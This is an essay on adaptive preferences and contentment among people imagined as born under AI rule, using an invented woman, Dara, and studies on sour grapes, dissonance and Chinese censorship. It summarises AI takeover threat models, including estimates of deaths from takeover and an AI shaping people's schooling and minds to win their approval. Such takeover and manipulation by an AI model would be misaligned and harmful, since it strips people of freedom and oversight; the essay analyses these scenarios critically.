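# Adaptive preferences and contentment among people born under AI rule

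## People born under AI rule, and the terms needed to judge their contentment

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or gives up under the influence of the options she has or seems to have. Philosophers and economists have mainly applied the idea to people who ask for little because they have little, such as a wife who wants no say in her own household or a slave who says he has no wish to be free. It also applies to people born under the rule of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI), who might want nothing beyond what it allowed them. Such people would live in AI custody, a condition in which an AI controls where and how people live and no one can overrule or remove it. It is unclear whether their contentment would be their own, and whether it would make their position any less bad.

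Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the American magazine *Life* in 1970 that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (Darrach, 1970, *Shaky, the first electronic person*). Minsky and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected that a computer able to write programs would soon design a better computer, which would then design a better one still, until nobody could keep track of what the machines were doing. By then, governments might have handed them control of the economy and the armed forces. Minsky compared unplugging such a system to cutting off a country's food supply.

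Darrach also reports that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which did not happen. The remark about pets could still hold at a later date, but only if the machines had some reason to keep people.

### Why an AI might keep people alive

One common argument is that a powerful AI would lose almost nothing by keeping people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions and are expanding industry very fast. He estimates that sparing humans would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the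 forum LessWrong, similarly guesses that an AI that killed everyone would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more than it would otherwise have.

If sparing people takes so little, a very faint motive would be enough. The AI might have picked up some slight concern for people, or someone else might give it a reason to keep them alive, for instance aliens it meets later who care what happened to humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at perhaps 85 per cent. It could still fail to save people if the AI were impatient, or if several AIs were racing one another and none could wait. Allowing for the people a takeover might kill directly, he estimates that an AI takeover would carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and kill around half of the people now alive. He calls his notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative. One reader accepted the outline of the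 argument but replied that he could not put the chance of even a little caring above 10 to 15 per cent, and nobody has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

Survival on these terms could be grim. Redwood Research allows that an AI with only a trace of concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them as software. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, is more hopeful about people's comfort. It argues that farm animals suffer as a by-product of farmers getting something out of them, whereas a fully developed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human being) would need nothing from people and so would have no such reason to treat them badly. If it cared about people as much as most humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses they could easily save, it could give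 them excellent lives using a tiny share of the universe's resources, though they would have no prospect of a larger share.

Self-interest might also lead an AI to keep people alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, borrows from economists' models of autocrats and assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants what people produce, it has no rivals, and people cannot flee. If it is patient, it does best by taking only part of their output and leaving them enough to keep producing. This resembles taxation by a ruler whom nobody can depose. The argument requires people to keep making something the AI could not get more efficiently without them, which is a large assumption over the long run.

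In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They reject outright the idea that it would keep people around. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a short piece that accompanies the book, they point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. The horses that remained were useful for something, or somebody loved them. They argue that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could put the same matter and energy to better use, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them.

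Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about people even a little. They also doubt that a little caring would help, because a faint preference for keeping people would get mixed up with the AI's other preferences. Human conservationists want to protect nature, yet given the means, many of them would alter the parasites whose larvae eat living animals from the inside. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* suggests that an AI with a similar urge might breed people who had no musicality or never felt lonely. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds the possibility of an AI that lets humanity grow and change but steers the change towards its own odd tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of how caring can go wrong, but they forecast that no people would be left.

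AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes an extreme case. In one of its two endings, the AI kills all humans and stores only their genomes and brain scans. It later fills its offices with engineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of whatever they see. Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives. It is doubtful that such creatures would count as surviving people. Even for people now alive, Redwood Research considers it a kind of death if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent to make them approve of the AI.

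An AI's reason for keeping people would affect what they came to want. An AI that kept them because it took few resources and was faintly decent might leave their minds alone. One that taxed them would gain from subjects who worked and did not dwell on escape, and one that liked human approval would have reason to shape people to give it.

### The Dara case

A wolf in a cage has lost a life it once had. Most pets have only ever lived in human care, and breeders may have chosen their ancestors for adapting well to it. People in AI custody would be in a similar position after a few generations, when those who remembered human self-government had died and everyone alive had been born under the AI's rule.

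Dara is an invented example of a person born under AI rule. She is 30 and lives in a settlement of 20,000 people that an AI supplies and rules. She is healthy and has friends and work. She may not leave, change a rule or have a child without permission. She says she wants none of these things.

Any of five histories could lie behind her words:

1. She has never met the idea of another life.
2. She tried to leave at 16. The AI stopped her, and in time she ceased to want to go.
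3. The AI chose her schooling, her stories and her companions so that the wish would not arise.
4. She has studied life outside, weighed it against her own and prefers to stay, though she could not leave if she changed her mind.
5. She is pretending.

Dara says the same thing in all five cases and may well behave the same way. Her contentment is hard to judge partly because "does not want to leave" can mean either that she has no wish to leave or that she wishes to stay. The Dara who has never met the idea of another life has no wish to leave, much as most people have no wish about a town they have never heard of. The Dara who studied life outside wishes to stay, and might still wish to if the gates opened. The Dara who tried to leave at 16 is harder to place. She may have grown fond of the settlement, or she may be like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, in the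 fable used by the social theorist Jon Elster. An observer could learn a good deal about which it was if the gates were opened, but in AI custody only the AI can open them.

The histories can also overlap. An AI that selected Dara's schoolbooks could later let her study life outside, using only books it had also selected. She would read carefully, weigh both sides and decide to stay, but she would have seen only what the AI gave her. Whether she belongs with the woman who made up her own mind or with the woman whose upbringing the AI designed is a matter of degree.

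A contented subject is a person under another's unchecked power who sincerely wants no more than that power allows. Someone who only pretends to want no more is not a contented subject.

### The terms, and the questions they separate

Under the broad definition, three of the women have adaptive preferences: the one who gave up at 16, the one who never encountered the idea of another life, and the one whose schooling the AI arranged, though in her case someone planned the fit between her wants and her options. It is unclear whether the woman who studied life outside has one, because knowing that she could not leave may or may not have influenced her.

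Some authors use the term more narrowly, for wants that also harm the person who has them or that lack autonomy. The narrow use is awkward here because, if harm is part of the definition, nobody can say whether Dara's preference is adaptive until they have decided whether it harms her, which is one of the things in dispute. The broad use leaves that question open. It also covers many innocent wants, since a man of 50 who no longer hopes to play professional football has adapted too. Calling a preference adaptive in the broad sense describes how it arose, and any criticism of it needs a separate argument.

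One such criticism is that the want is not the person's own. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own wants and values, and theories differ on what makes a want or value one's own. On a procedural theory, this depends on how the person formed the want or whether she endorses it, not on its content. The five Daras may well differ in autonomy on such a theory. On a relational theory, a person's social relations help to cause her autonomy or are part of what it consists in. On some relational theories, needing permission to have a child counts against the autonomy of all five, whatever their histories.

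Whether Dara is free is a separate question. Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices without one's control, whether or not it does. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The AI's power over Dara meets this definition in all five histories, and would even if the AI granted all her requests. Sparrow concludes that the pets of kind owners are unfree. On another view, a person is free as long as nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants. In that case, it may matter a great deal that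 Dara does not want to leave.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Dara's health and friendships add to her welfare on almost any account. Her contentment does too, if welfare consists in feeling satisfied or in getting what one wants. But if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, she could be contented and still lack some of those things. A person can also have more autonomy than others but lower welfare. The pretender knows exactly what she wants and perhaps has the best claim of the five to wants of her own, but she lives with a secret and may well be the unhappiest.

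Even if Dara's wants are her own and her life goes well, there is a further question of whether her acceptance justifies the AI's rule. Acceptance can be evidence that a rule does little harm, and it can be consent, which gives a ruler permission it would otherwise lack. Dara's acceptance might be fair evidence even though she has no alternative. It is much weaker as consent, because refusing would have changed nothing and because the AI already ruled her before she was old enough to accept or refuse anything. She also speaks for only one person in 20,000. And if the AI brought about her acceptance through her schooling, it can hardly cite that acceptance in its own defence. Whether or not her acceptance justifies the AI's rule, it might help that rule last longer, because people who do not want to leave do not look for a way out.

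## How wants come to fit what is available

The Dara who tried to leave at 16 and later lost interest is close to the standard example of an adaptive preference, the fox who calls the grapes he cannot reach sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Since the fox does not want the grapes, such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping him away from them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he believes he cannot have them, so his wants can hardly justify keeping him away. An AI that stopped Dara at 16 would face the same difficulty if it defended the locked gates by saying she no longer wanted to leave.

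### The fox's change of mind

On Elster's account, the fox first wants the grapes and finds that he cannot get them. The frustration is painful, so he relieves it by thinking less of the grapes until he no longer wants them. He does not notice this change, which Elster describes as happening "behind the back" of the agent (quoted in Colburn, 2011, *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*). The fox would say he is indifferent because of how the grapes taste, though anyone watching would say it is because he cannot reach them. Dara might likewise say that she stays because her friends are here, when the main cause is that the AI stopped her 14 years ago.

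Wants can come to fit a person's options in other ways. Someone who moves to a village because she cannot afford the city may find after a few years that she likes the village better. She has learned what village life is like, and would probably still prefer it if she could afford the city. In precommitment, a person's want shapes her options, as when someone who wants to stop drinking keeps no alcohol in the house. In manipulation, another party shapes the want, usually for its own purposes, whereas the fox stops wanting the grapes without anyone persuading it. Limits can also make people want a thing more. Elster calls such wants counteradaptive. If an AI forbade people to leave, for example, some of them might want to leave much more than before.

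Character planning is harder to tell apart from sour grapes. A person sees that something is out of reach and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. Elster thinks this can be good for a person's autonomy, while sour grapes damages it. At 16, Dara might have told herself that the gates would stay shut and that she did not mean to spend her life staring at them, and then worked in the orchard until she loved it. She would now say exactly what the fox-like Dara says.

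Elster describes some signs that help distinguish sour grapes from character planning. Sour grapes tends to overshoot. The fox not only stops wanting the grapes but insults them, whereas a character planner can fit her wants to her options exactly. The fox also runs down what he cannot have, while the planner usually learns to value what she can have. By these signs, contempt for the outside world would make Dara look more like the fox than warmth about the orchard would.

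Colburn takes these signs as descriptions of typical cases and looks for a strict distinction behind them. He finds three candidates in Elster's work and rejects them all. First, Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. Second, he calls it unconscious, but most wants arise unconsciously, including the wish to eat or sleep, and nobody thinks worse of them for that. Third, he says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while a planner's "meta-preferences", her preferences about what to prefer, shape hers. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she did not have such disobedient wants. If she brings herself to wash them gladly, a meta-preference has shaped her preference. Yet she may have acquired that meta-preference by sour grapes, because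 her society offers so little to an independent-minded woman. Colburn proposes instead that the problem is influences that work only while the person is unaware of them.

A further sign is whether the want comes back when the option does. In Elster's examples it comes back quickly. To explain this, Hugh Breakey argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) that the fox never stopped liking grapes, but fell into a habit of dwelling on their faults and feeling disgust at them, which hid his want. If someone brought him a ladder, he would soon admit that he had wanted them all along. On this reading, a want that returns at once probably never left. If the want stays away, that suggests the person has changed, though it does not show whether she learned something, trained herself or just got used to things.

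Breakey treats this habit of disgust as one of five changes that writers on adaptive preferences tend to run together. The Dara who tried to leave at 16 could have undergone any of them:

- She came to believe that wanting to leave was wicked, and resists a wish she still has.
- She learned that nothing she did made any difference, or that her wishes did not count, and stopped acting on them.
- She dropped the wish because it brought her only frustration. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defends it as reasonable.
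- She persuaded herself, with no evidence, that life outside is horrible.
- She fell into the habit of feeling disgust whenever she thought about leaving.

The woman who thinks the wish to leave is wicked still has that wish, and so does the woman who has given up acting on it. If Breakey is right about the fox, the woman who feels disgust has it too. None of these three is clearly contented, although all of them might tell a visitor that they did not want to go. The woman who dropped the wish and the woman who believes life outside is horrible are both sincere, but the second is mistaken, and accurate news from outside alone might change her mind. Elster's chapter opens with a remark on a related difference by S.-C. Kolm, who says, roughly, that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

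### Deprivation from childhood

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought adaptive preferences into debates about poverty and the position of women. They judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and they cite adaptation as a reason not to rely on how satisfied people say they are. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still rank high in happiness if she has learned to have "realistic" desires and to "take pleasure in small mercies". His description applies equally to people who once hoped for more and people who never did.

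Nussbaum's account explicitly allows for the latter. She counts preferences as deformed when they come from injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit, and ignorance and habit can shape preferences without any disappointment. A girl who has never heard of a woman owning land has nothing to be frustrated about. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concedes that her list of central capabilities includes many things that women in the past did not want, and some that many women still do not pursue. She keeps them on the list but asks only that women have these capabilities, and leaves them free not to use them. If being able to leave home belongs on such a list, Dara should be able to leave whether or not she ever wants to.

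Robeyns describes adaptation in this literature as deprived people adjusting over time to poor circumstances and reporting more satisfaction than those circumstances warrant. This is much wider than sour grapes, because it compares how people feel with how they live, largely regardless of how the gap arose. It can even cover people whose options are now open. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that, among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. Something similar could happen in Dara's settlement, where the AI would now give Dara permission to have a child, but she may never have thought of asking because it refused her aunt.

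The philosopher Serene Khader argued in 2011 that Elster's account leaves out many of the cases that people call adaptive preferences. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that did not favour that flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it in better conditions. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and basic because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about a full account of a good life.

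Khader also warns development workers about three mistakes that lead them to see adaptive preferences where there are none, and an outsider who met Dara could make any of them. He could think her psychology stops her from asking to leave, when the reason is her circumstances: the AI always refuses, and her wants may be quite ordinary. He could overlook a trade-off, for instance if anyone who asks to leave loses her place in the orchard. Or he could fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well, such as living closely with people she has known since birth.

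*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing "preferences" with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. These distinctions would help with Dara, because the right response to her depends on what has adapted. If she believes nobody can survive outside, someone could tell her the truth. If she keeps quiet to protect her place in the orchard, she has made a choice, and changing the rules would probably change it. Values are the hardest to alter, because they are tied to a person's sense of who she is. Trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict and distress, and can leave her less able to act for herself. Some values are sacred to a community, so even weighing them against other things violates them. If the Dara whose schooling the AI arranged has learned to treat its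 care as sacred, a well-meant offer to talk over the alternatives might hurt her badly.

### People who never lost an option

Elster's account does not fit the Dara who has never encountered the idea of another life. She has lost no option, so she has no frustration to relieve and no want to belittle. Elster explains the preference by a belief that leaving is impossible, and she has no such belief. Checking whether the want returns when the option does would not help either. If the gates opened and she left a month later, she might have discovered a new want, as people do when they try a food for the first time. If she stayed, it might only mean that a place she had just heard of did not yet attract her.

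On Elster's account, sour grapes might be common among people who lived through an AI takeover. Far fewer of their grandchildren would have adaptive preferences, even with equally narrow options, because many of the grandchildren would never have hoped for anything else. This is an odd result if the worry is that people want little because they have little, and it is a good reason to count habituation as adaptation.

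Doing so risks counting too much. Everyone grows up without most of the ideas that people have had or will have. A peasant in twelfth-century France did not want antibiotics, but it seems a stretch to say that he had adapted to the lack of them. If every missing idea counts, nearly all wants are adaptive, including those of free people, and the term no longer distinguishes Dara's wants from theirs. It also seems wrong to say that a want she never had has changed.

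A reasonable compromise is to count a missing idea as adaptation when the closed option helps explain why the idea is missing. The peasant did not want antibiotics because nobody had invented them. His lack of interest in choosing his rulers is closer to Dara's case, since people who had no prospect of choosing them had little reason to discuss it. In Dara's settlement, the generation that lost its freedom may have talked about it constantly, and their children less, because there was no point. By the time Dara was born, nobody mentioned it. Her great-grandparents would then have gone through the frustration and giving up that Elster describes, and she would have inherited the result. An AI could also produce the same result faster by keeping the idea out of schoolbooks, though that would be closer to manipulation.

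Even if this counts as adaptation, Dara has no earlier want to recover. If Breakey is right, the fox does have one, so a rescuer with a ladder could claim to be giving him what he really wanted. A rescuer might still be right to open the gates for this Dara, but he would need a reason other than her hidden wishes.

### Which histories each definition catches

The main rival definitions of adaptive preferences differ on what sets them apart. Elster defines them by how they form. He thought they lack autonomy, but he defined autonomy only as "a mere residual", what remains after one removes the wants that sour grapes and similar mechanisms have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because if autonomy just means the absence of such wants, their lack of autonomy cannot explain what is wrong with them.

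Other writers make a lack of autonomy part of the definition of adaptive preferences. They then need a separate way to tell when autonomy is missing. The philosopher David Enoch argues that adaptive preferences involve a deficit in autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. Suppose that one violinist gives up her ambitions after an injury and another gives them up because her town's orchestra refuses women. Both have adapted, but on Enoch's view only the second has a deficit in autonomy. Nussbaum makes a compatible point about limits that nobody imposed. She counts accepting that human beings cannot fly as an adaptive preference, and one that leaves people better off. If a disaster the AI did not cause had left Dara's settlement as the only habitable place on Earth, her lack of interest in leaving might be equally unobjectionable.

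Khader's definition turns on harm to the person. The table applies these definitions to the five histories, using Enoch's view for autonomy.

| Dara's history | By process: an unnoticed change that relieves frustration | By autonomy: injustice helped cause the adaptation | By harm: the want conflicts with basic flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has never met the idea of another life | No | Yes, if the AI's rule is unjust and a missing idea counts as adaptation | Only if flourishing requires some control over how one lives |
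| She tried to leave at 16 and lost interest | Yes, unless she trained herself or came to know the settlement better | Yes, if the AI's rule is unjust | Only if flourishing requires some control over how one lives |
| The AI arranged her upbringing | No, because she had no want to frustrate | Yes, if the AI's rule is unjust and planned wants count as adaptation | Only if flourishing requires some control over how one lives |
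| She studied life outside and prefers to stay | No, unless the locked gates swayed her without her noticing | Only if the locked gates swayed her | Probably not, since she might have preferred the same life in better conditions |
| She is pretending | No | No | No |

Elster's definition clearly covers only one of the five. A definition based on autonomy may cover three or four, but anyone who uses it must first decide whether the AI's rule is unjust. It also gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what Dara says, because it implies that her wants are not really hers. A definition based on harm avoids that, since people who use it can accept that she knows her own mind and still hold that what she wants is bad for her. They must then show that it is bad for her, and she lacks nothing on a short list of basic goods.

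Breakey offers a possible argument for adding some control over one's life to the list. He observes that people can adapt to many grim circumstances but respond to widespread powerlessness with helplessness and resignation. Control may therefore be a human need, because needs are the things people cannot adapt to going without. This argument is hard to use on Dara's behalf, though. If she is really content, either she has enough control over small matters to meet the need, or people can adapt to a lack of control after all.

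Khader's third condition is also hard to apply because it depends on what Dara would have wanted in better circumstances. The answer is easy for hunger, since almost everyone who can eat enough does so. But many free people never leave their home town, take no interest in changing the rules they live under, or do not want children, so Dara's case alone is little evidence of adaptation. It would be much stranger if nobody in a settlement of 20,000 people had any of these wants. The locked gates would then probably be part of the explanation, even if no one could say whose wants they had shaped.

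## Evidence on how far people's wants adapt, and whether they recover

It is an empirical question how far the locked gates would explain people's lack of interest in leaving, and whether their wish to leave would return if the gates opened. Nobody has lived in AI custody, so the evidence comes from people under milder limits. Psychologists have mostly studied small restrictions lasting minutes or days, and economists have studied people whose governments censor the news or rewrite schoolbooks.

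### Limits that look permanent

Psychologists have conflicting findings about how people react to losing a freedom. Sometimes people talk themselves into liking the restriction, which psychologists call rationalisation. At other times they resent it and value the lost freedom more, which is called reactance. In 1966, for example, Jack Brehm and colleagues found that people rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Elster describes much the same two reactions as sour grapes and counteradaptive wants.

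Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, drew on Elster to predict that people would find an outcome more desirable as it came to seem more likely. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people will come to accept a restriction if it is definite and permanent, but will resist it if there is any chance of escaping it.

They tested this first on 76 undergraduates, who all read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some read nothing else. Others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain liked the lower limits more than those who had read only the experts' view. Students who thought the law still needed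 a vote liked them less, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Only students who drove often showed these reactions.

The second experiment, with 258 residents of the United States, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People facing a ban that was certain to take effect said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. People facing a ban that officials might still reject said it mattered more, even when the chance of rejection was small. Half of the participants read the same material about India instead, and their attitudes hardly varied. This makes it unlikely that people thought the ban was sensible just because it was certain to take effect, since they could have drawn the same conclusion about India.

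These results fit the Dara who tried to leave at 16. She presumably thought then that she might get out, and lost interest once it was clear that the AI would always stop her. The results also suggest that a slim chance of escape could revive her interest. In discussing the uprisings that were spreading through the Middle East as they wrote, Laurin and colleagues similarly suggest that citizens rationalise what a regime does while it feels permanent, but may turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. If one AI ruled everywhere, Dara would never hear such news.

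Speed limits are far milder than lifelong confinement, however. Laurin and colleagues accept that people might not rationalise a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Needing an AI's permission to have a child seems closer to that than to a phone ban. The groups were also small, at 25 to 35 people each, and participants answered soon after reading about the law, whereas Dara has had 14 years. The Dara who has never met the idea of another life is more like the students who seldom drove. She has never used the freedom she lacks, so the experiments give no reason to think she has rationalised anything.

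Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), compared attitudes before and after three real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new limits on smoking in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People already knew each change was coming, but they viewed it more favourably once it took effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin says that people then start "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it". Their attitudes shifted too soon for them to have learned much from living with the changes, so they were probably not like the villager who comes to prefer village life because she has tried it.

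Dara may have known all her life that the gates were locked, but the rule never stopped her from doing anything until she was 16, and her change of mind might date from then. Such shifts vary in size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

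Certainty may not be needed if people do not notice the limit. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and colleagues found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had other things to think about. A child who grew up behind gates that nobody mentioned might therefore accept them without a struggle. This could describe the Dara who has never heard of another way of life. People in an experiment, however, do know of other ways of life, even when they are not thinking about them.

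### How solid the laboratory evidence is

Much of this research builds on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs or actions conflict, and so change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Elster's fox relieves its frustration in a similar way. Psychologists have tested the theory for decades, but two of their main methods have proved weaker than they seemed.

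In the free-choice experiment, participants rank a set of items, such as 15 art prints, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The print they chose usually moves up and the one they rejected moves down. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that these shifts would happen even if nobody's tastes changed, because rankings are imprecise and choices give further information about what people like. Someone who picks the print she ranked seventh over the one she ranked ninth probably does prefer it, perhaps by more than her ranking showed, so it will tend to rise when she ranks the prints again.

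To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 participants rank a set of prints twice. Half chose between two of the prints between the rankings, and the other half chose after both. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, whose choice came too late to have caused the change. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 participants knew for certain that they would receive the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 among those who chose afterwards, which suggests that choosing might have had some effect of its own.

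Later work supports a moderate effect of choice on preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's proof is incorrect as stated, though Chen and Risen's experiments do not depend on it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the problem Chen and Risen raised. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that it was due to researchers publishing only their successes.

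A visitor to Dara's settlement could easily repeat the mistake that Chen and Risen identified. Suppose he found that the people who had stopped asking to leave no longer cared about leaving. Giving up might have changed them, or the people who cared least might have given up first. He could tell which had happened only if he knew how much each person had wanted to leave before giving up.

In the other method, people argue for something they oppose. According to dissonance theory, those who feel free to refuse should move further towards the view they argued for, because they cannot tell themselves that they had no choice. Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect of this kind in 1983, with only ten people in each group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people for a larger version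 in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants were reminded that they could refuse and then wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, some were told to write such arguments, and others wrote a neutral essay.

Participants who felt free to refuse were no more favourable to the policy afterwards than those who wrote on instruction. Both groups were somewhat more favourable than people who wrote the neutral essay, and for those who felt free to refuse the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Arguing for a view they rejected also made people more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. But the most uncomfortable participants tended to be the least favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their minds to feel better. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, that small samples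 and other weaknesses are widespread in dissonance research.

None of this refutes Elster, because his fox cannot reach the grapes, whereas the experiments asked people to make a choice or write an essay. But it weakens the evidence that people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort, which is the part of Elster's account that is hardest to observe directly.

The result about essays may be more relevant to the Dara whose schooling the AI arranged. If writing arguments on instruction changes people's attitudes as much as writing them freely, then school essays in praise of the AI might make its pupils a little fonder of it, even if they had to write them. The experiment measured attitudes after one short essay, though, and Dara might have written hundreds. The effect might build up over the years, or she might get bored and stop thinking about what she wrote.

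System justification theory, a related idea in social psychology, holds that people are motivated to see their society as legitimate. One version predicts that this motivation should be strongest among the most disadvantaged people, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested this with American and international surveys of 151,794 people. On average, disadvantaged groups were about as likely as others, or less likely, to see the system as legitimate. Some other surveys have found the predicted pattern, but Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.’s (2021) Test*, reanalysed data from one large study and often found the opposite, even in very unequal societies, although inequality sometimes narrowed the gap between people of high and low status.

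People with less power are therefore not necessarily more accepting. But poor people in these surveys could generally see that others were better off. In Dara's settlement, all 20,000 people might be equally powerless, and none would have a richer neighbour to envy.

### Students with access to uncensored news

The best evidence about people who do not know what they are missing comes from Beijing. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students there from 2015 to 2017. About 330 already used software to get round China's internet censorship. Chen and Yang gave about two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to such software. For four months, they also encouraged many of these students to visit blocked foreign news sites. They encouraged some students without the software too, to check whether encouragement had an effect by itself.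 They first sent newsletters about the sites, then ran four quizzes with a prize of $2.50 each. Students could find the answers in a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Free access alone made very little difference. Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, puts the share who read foreign news at under 5 per cent. Students who were also encouraged went from almost no time on the Chinese *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with about 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website for American subscribers. They kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when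 the free subscription ran out.

What they read changed their views. According to SCCEI, the newly exposed students were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, reported 21.3 per cent less trust in the Chinese government, and were 64 per cent more likely to plan to study abroad after graduating. They were more pessimistic about the economy, too. But Chen and Yang found no rise in protest or other direct action, and the overall shift was moderate. Access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th when all the students were ranked by their knowledge, attitudes and plans combined.

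Fear does not seem to explain why so few students read foreign news unprompted. The students knew the software recorded their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. Prizes of $2.50 also probably would not have overcome a serious fear of the government. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much uncensored news was worth to them. Once they had read some, they trusted it more and were willing to pay more for it.

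The Dara who has never heard of another way of life might respond similarly. If the gates opened, she might need to spend time outside before she knew whether she wanted to go. In an earlier draft, Chen and Yang report that the effects were largest among students with few other sources of uncensored information, such as those from poorer backgrounds. Dara has no other sources, so news from outside might affect her even more, though she might also find it too strange to believe.

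The students were not much like her, though. Almost all of them already knew what the software was for, and many knew people who used it. About 69 per cent said at the start that they did not trust the central government, and the figure was nearly the same when they could answer without revealing their individual views. Many were therefore already dissatisfied but did not look for news that might have supported their doubts. Someone who never looks for an alternative may be contented, or may not expect to find anything worth having.

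It also matters whether people lose something they already had. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. Research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, cited by Chen and Yang, found that many users then obtained software to get round the block and visited other forbidden sites for the first time. During the Beijing experiment, in April 2016, a group of the students learned that the authorities had blocked *The Economist* because of its coverage of China's leaders, and they began to spend much more time reading it. If these reactions are typical, an AI would face more resistance just after imposing restrictions than after keeping them in place for a century.

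Knowledge spread only slowly from one student to another. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the whole student population, which predicted that most students would still not learn about censored events even if many more had free access. If every student also received encouragement like that in the experiment, enough would read foreign news for the whole population to become informed. Yang concludes in an article for the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

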